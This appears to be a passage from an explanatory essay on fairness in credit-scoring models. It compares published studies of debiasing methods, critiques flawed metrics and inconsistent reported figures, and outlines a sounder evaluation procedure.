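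The profit formula is unusual. It counts a gain of 0.27 per euro on a repaid loan and an average loss of only 0.275 on a default, because it assumes that more than half of defaults cost the lender nothing. It also subtracts 0.27 for each repayer the lender refuses, on top of the forgone income. Refusing a repayer therefore costs nearly twice as much as approving a defaulter. For the lender that breaks even at a score of 620, approving a defaulter costs 4.6 times as much as refusing a repayer. In the British dataset, where 4% of borrowers defaulted, the ordinary scorecard approved 55% of applicants and earned 0.018 per euro, while approving everyone would have earned about 0.24 by the same formula. The percentages in the last column are therefore changes from a scorecard that was far from maximising profit, and they are a poor guide to what a real lender would lose.

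Platt scaling's poor results illustrate how a calibrated score can widen an approval gap. In the British data, the approval gap rose from 0.31 to 0.68, though so few people defaulted that the base-rate gap must have been much smaller. When nearly everyone is likely to repay, scores fall within a narrow range. If the cutoff is in the middle of that range, a small difference between groups can put most of one group below it.

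### What went wrong with the equalised odds correction

The equalised odds correction made the signed average 11% worse, partly because Kozodoi and colleagues averaged percentage changes. A gap can shrink by at most 100%, but even a small gap that doubles counts as a 100% deterioration. The gap narrowed on four datasets and widened on three. It fell from 0.41 to 0.04 on the 2009 data-mining competition's records, but more than doubled on the Taiwanese data, from 0.09 to 0.19. The average gap across all seven datasets fell from 0.22 to 0.17.

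Some bad failures remain. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, the measure rose from 0.14 to 0.28. The test set had about 1,200 people under 25, too many for chance to explain a figure that large. Cancellation between the two gaps can't explain it either, because cancellation makes the signed average too small.

On each dataset, every method's approval rate was within two percentage points of the ordinary scorecard's. Moving both groups to a shared TPR and FPR would usually change the approval rate by more than that, so the researchers may have applied a new cutoff after the correction, which would have undone it. This is an inference from the results, but it would also help explain the lost profit.

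The 16% fall in the correction's area under the curve is misleading for another reason. The correction produces yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, and a decision has a lower area under the curve than the score behind it. In Group A of the running example, joining the three cutoffs with straight lines gives an area of 0.83, while the lender's present decisions alone give 0.75, even though nobody's decision has changed.

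Other experiments suggest that the correction works when there is enough data. Giang and colleagues applied it to a neural network on the Taiwanese card data, with 9,000 people in the test set and sex as the protected attribute. The sum of the TPR and FPR gaps fell from 0.088 to 0.014, while balanced accuracy fell from 0.611 to 0.607. On German Credit, with 300 people in the test set, the sum rose for three of the four models they corrected and stayed the same for the fourth.

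### Why the two gaps rise and fall together

Kozodoi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.95 between the approval gap and the signed average, so sorting the tested models by either measure gives almost the same order. They infer that a lender needs only one of the two criteria, and that their result contradicts the theoretical claim that fairness criteria are mutually exclusive.

A method that narrows the TPR and FPR gaps together reduces both the approval gap and the signed average. Both measures combine these two gaps, but the approval gap also includes a term for unequal base rates, which are the same for every method tested on a dataset. Suppose the TPR and FPR gaps are equal, the base rates are 0.90 and 0.80, and Group B's TPR exceeds its FPR by 0.50. The base-rate term is then 0.05, so the approval gap is 0.05 larger than the signed average.

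| TPR gap and FPR gap, A minus B | Approval gap | Signed average, sign removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The two measures fall together until the last step, where removing the approval gap creates a gap in error rates. Approval gaps in the seven datasets ran from 0.02 to 0.68, so most comparisons were between models in the upper rows. A correlation over that whole range doesn't help much in choosing among the best few methods, where the criteria conflict. In German Credit, for example, the equalised odds correction had a smaller approval gap than reject option classification (0.08 against 0.11) but a larger signed average (0.15 against 0.09).

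The choice of measure also raises the correlation, because the signed average resembles demographic parity by construction. The larger of the two absolute gaps might follow the approval gap less closely. In one of Giang and colleagues' German Credit results, a naive Bayes model had an approval gap of 0.002 but gaps of 0.06 among repayers and 0.10 among defaulters. This shows how much the two measures can differ, but there are too few test records, and the sex variable is too unreliable, for it to be evidence about how the model treats women.

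### Perfect fairness from useless models

Giang and colleagues compared 22 combinations of models and debiasing methods on five datasets, each split once at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing. Some of their best fairness results come from models that make the same decision for every applicant. On German Credit, a neural network trained on learned fair representations had no gap in approval rate, TPR or FPR. Its balanced accuracy was 0.5, and its accuracy of 70% is what a lender would get by approving everyone. On the 2009 competition data, AdaFair also had no gaps and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, yet Giang and colleagues describe its performance as superior because it had the best value on six of nine measures.

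They also write that AdaFair improved both accuracy and fairness on all five datasets, but their results don't support this. On German Credit, it was less accurate than naive Bayes (71% against 73%) and had a larger approval gap. On a dataset of 690 credit card applications, it was the most accurate model but had an approval gap of 0.10, compared with 0.05 for naive Bayes.

Two models were nearly perfect classifiers on the Central Asian dataset. AdaFair predicted 99.4% of outcomes correctly, and an ordinary neural network predicted 99.3%. Both had approval gaps of 0.030 between women and men, but their gaps in true positive rate were only 0.0001 and their gaps in false positive rate about 0.012. Nearly all of the approval gap must therefore come from unequal base rates. The model that closed the gap did so by giving everyone the same prediction, which lowered accuracy to 91%, but it would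 still rank first on demographic parity alone.

### German Credit, about 100 times over

Arévalo and Oliva trained and tested each model about 100 times, judging by the width of their intervals. This table shows their results for logistic regression on German Credit, with borrowers divided at age 25. Negative figures mean lower rates for younger borrowers, if the researchers subtracted in the usual order.

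| | Accuracy | Approval gap (95% interval) | Signed average of TPR and FPR gaps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 74.2% | −0.107 (−0.123 to −0.091) | −0.096 (−0.114 to −0.078) |
| Averaging over both groups | 73.8% | −0.051 (−0.065 to −0.036) | −0.032 (−0.048 to −0.017) |
| Equalised odds correction | 71.9% | −0.029 (−0.045 to −0.013) | −0.014 (−0.032 to 0.005) |
| Reject option classification | 68.4% | 0.006 (−0.016 to 0.027) | 0.025 (0.004 to 0.046) |

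The equalised odds correction worked as intended here, but it lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Averaging removed about half the approval gap with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers compared averaging only with the original model and three older corrections. A model trained without age might have done just as well, since averaging over both groups is mainly a way of ignoring age after the model has learned to use it.

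The narrow intervals describe only the average over repeated splits of the same 1,000 records. More repetitions could make them arbitrarily narrow without providing any more information about other borrowers. Results from single runs varied much more. The approval gap after averaging had a standard deviation of 0.071, larger than the gap itself. A researcher who used one split, as Giang and colleagues did, could easily have found that any of these methods was the best.

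### Rates that cannot be right

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) reports fairness improvements with unusually little loss of predictive performance on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Membership of the protected group was estimated from surnames and ZIP codes. A logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. Reweighing raised this ratio to 0.85 and lowered the area under the curve only from 0.734 to 0.723. Boosted trees with adversarial debiasing had a ratio of 0.84 and an area under the curve of 0.765. Reject option classification gave a neural network a ratio of 0.81 and cut its gap in true positive rates by about 45%.

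The study's starting figures are inconsistent. The approval gap of 0.057 and the ratio of 0.67 together imply approval rates of about 17% and 12%. But 85% of the applicants repaid, so a model that approved at most 17% of them would refuse most of the repayers and classify at most about a third of applicants correctly. The reported accuracy is 78.5%. The two rates would make more sense as the shares predicted to default, but then the supposedly disadvantaged group would have the lower refusal rate. The improvements in the ratio therefore can't be relied on without the underlying rates.

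The study's design doesn't allow a ranking of the debiasing methods. Each method started from a different kind of model, so we can't tell how much of the difference between two results comes from the method.

### Meeting several criteria at once

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) describes a method intended to keep gaps between groups in approval rates, TPRs, FPRs and precision to about 0.05 at the same time. The method finds the TPRs and FPRs that each group's ROC curve allows, picks the most accurate combination that meets the limits on the gaps, and reaches it by mixing cutoffs and random decisions. Jiang and Dobriban tested it on the COMPAS reoffending data and on American census income data, using 50 random splits of each.

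For COMPAS, the table compares the original model, an existing method that targets only demographic parity, and Jiang and Dobriban's method.

| | Original | Demographic parity only | All four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% | 61% |
| Approval gap | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| TPR gap | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| FPR gap | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Precision gap | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The demographic parity and equalised odds gaps were both reduced to 0.06 or less, while accuracy fell by one percentage point. This was possible because the two gaps can both be small when the model is only moderately accurate. Their sum can't fall below the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. For a model that is right about two thirds of the time, with a base-rate gap of 0.12, that minimum is only around 0.04. It would be higher for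 a much better model.

Requiring equal precision reduced accuracy far more. On the income data, meeting all four criteria lowered accuracy from 79% to 69%. It also widened a gap that the method did not limit, the difference between groups in the share of people with negative predictions who turned out to be positive, from 0.08 to 0.23. In lending, these people would be refused applicants who would have repaid. When Jiang and Dobriban limited this gap and the gaps in precision and TPR, but dropped the other two criteria, accuracy fell to 57% and the approval gap rose to 0.48.

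They report that their method intervened in only 3% of decisions on the income data. Accuracy can't fall by ten percentage points unless at least 10% of decisions change, so the 3% figure evidently leaves out the decisions that changed when the method moved the cutoffs.

### Predicting the trade-off for larger models

Testing debiasing methods on a very large model can be too expensive for anyone except its developer. This matters in American disparate-impact cases, where a challenger may have to show that a less discriminatory model exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness from as few as seven small models.

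They measure performance by cross-entropy, a standard training loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Their formula gives the lowest loss at each demographic parity gap. Only one term in it depends on the model's size and the amount of training data, and that term shrinks predictably as they grow. Someone challenging a model trains small models with different penalties on the gap, fits the formula to the results, and extends the curve to the size of the disputed model. If the disputed model lies far from the curve, a better alternative probably exists.

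The derivation assumes that the protected attribute is unrelated to the other inputs and changes the odds of a good outcome by the same factor for everyone. In credit data, income and credit history usually differ between groups. If they didn't, a lender could eliminate the gap by leaving out the protected attribute. Cen and colleagues expect the formula to hold more widely. It did in simulations that broke some of their assumptions, but those used synthetic data. They also measure the gap as a difference in average scores, so a lender would still have to check approval rates at its own cutoff.

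### An approval gap smaller than the base-rate gap

An approval gap smaller than the base-rate gap is not necessarily justified or a sign of success, because TPR and FPR can still differ between groups. In German Credit, the base-rate gap between older and younger borrowers is about 0.15. Before any debiasing, Arévalo and Oliva's logistic regression had an approval gap of only 0.107, but its TPR and FPR were, on average, almost ten percentage points lower for younger borrowers.

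A classifier with errors should have a smaller approval gap than a perfect one. The earlier classifier approved 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups, and its approval gap was half the base-rate gap. If a classifier with similar predictions had an approval gap of more than half the base-rate gap, that would suggest unequal error rates. Approving nearly everyone also narrows the gap. At the lowest of the three earlier cutoffs, the approval gap is well below the base-rate gap, but the lender refuses 6% of repayers in Group B compared with 2% in Group A.

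A debiasing method can bring an approval gap below the base-rate gap by making predictions worse, by approving more defaulters from one group, or by treating repayers more equally. Only the third is clearly an improvement, and readers need each group's true and false positive rates to tell which has happened.

### How to compare methods fairly

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) challenged many published rankings of debiasing methods. In thousands of evaluations on several datasets, Cruz and Hardt found that adjusting a good model's decisions after training matched or beat the other methods they could test. They blamed conflicting earlier results on two mistakes: comparing methods that started from different models, and comparing methods that had narrowed the gap by different amounts. Both mistakes appear in the credit studies above.

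The running example shows how easily a comparison can mislead. The table lists the present decisions, then three alternatives that use the same scores. The third row applies a narrow reject option band, which refuses 70 people in Group A and approves 70 in Group B, assuming applicants are spread evenly between the cutoffs.

| | Demographic parity difference | Equalised odds difference | Error rate | Cost, in refused repayers |
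|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present cutoff | 0.14 | 0.10 | 18.0% | 751 |
| Lower cutoff for everyone | 0.06 | 0.05 | 14.8% | 1,114 |
| Narrow reject option band | 0 | 0.17 | 20.2% | 874 |
| Higher cutoff for Group A only | 0 | 0.09 | 23.6% | 813 |

Lowering the cutoff for everyone seems to make the model both fairer and more accurate, though it costs the lender 48% more. A debiasing method that happened to raise scores would seem to bring the same improvements. The methods in the last two rows both achieve demographic parity, but the reject option band has a lower error rate, a higher cost and a larger equalised odds gap. Researchers who report only accuracy and the approval gap would choose it.

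A sound comparison could follow these steps:

```
repeat over many random splits into training, validation and test records:
    train an ordinary model
    for each debiasing method, starting from the same kind of model:
        train versions with weak, medium and strong settings
    add a baseline: the ordinary model with a separate cutoff for each group
    set every version's cutoff by the same rule, on the validation records
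    on the test records, save for every version:
        both gaps, with their signs
        each group's base rate, approval rate, TPR, FPR and error rate
        the lender's profit or cost

compare versions that have the same profit, or the same gap
```

The cutoff rule could be a fixed break-even chance of repayment or a fixed overall approval rate, as long as every method uses the same one. Methods that set their own cutoffs for each group, such as the equalised odds correction, have to keep those cutoffs, so researchers should compare them with other methods at equal profit instead. Running each method at several settings gives a curve instead of a single point. The curve shows where the cost in profit starts to climb, and it keeps a method from coming out ahead just because someone tuned it for profit.

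The spread of results across repeated train-test splits shows how much a result depends on which records were used for training. Researchers also need confidence intervals based on the number of people in each group, to account for the chance that other borrowers would behave differently.

Separate cutoffs for each group are a useful baseline even where the law forbids a lender to use them, because researchers can still calculate what they would achieve. If a complicated training method narrows the gap no further at the same profit, its main advantage is that the lender doesn't need to know an applicant's group when it decides.
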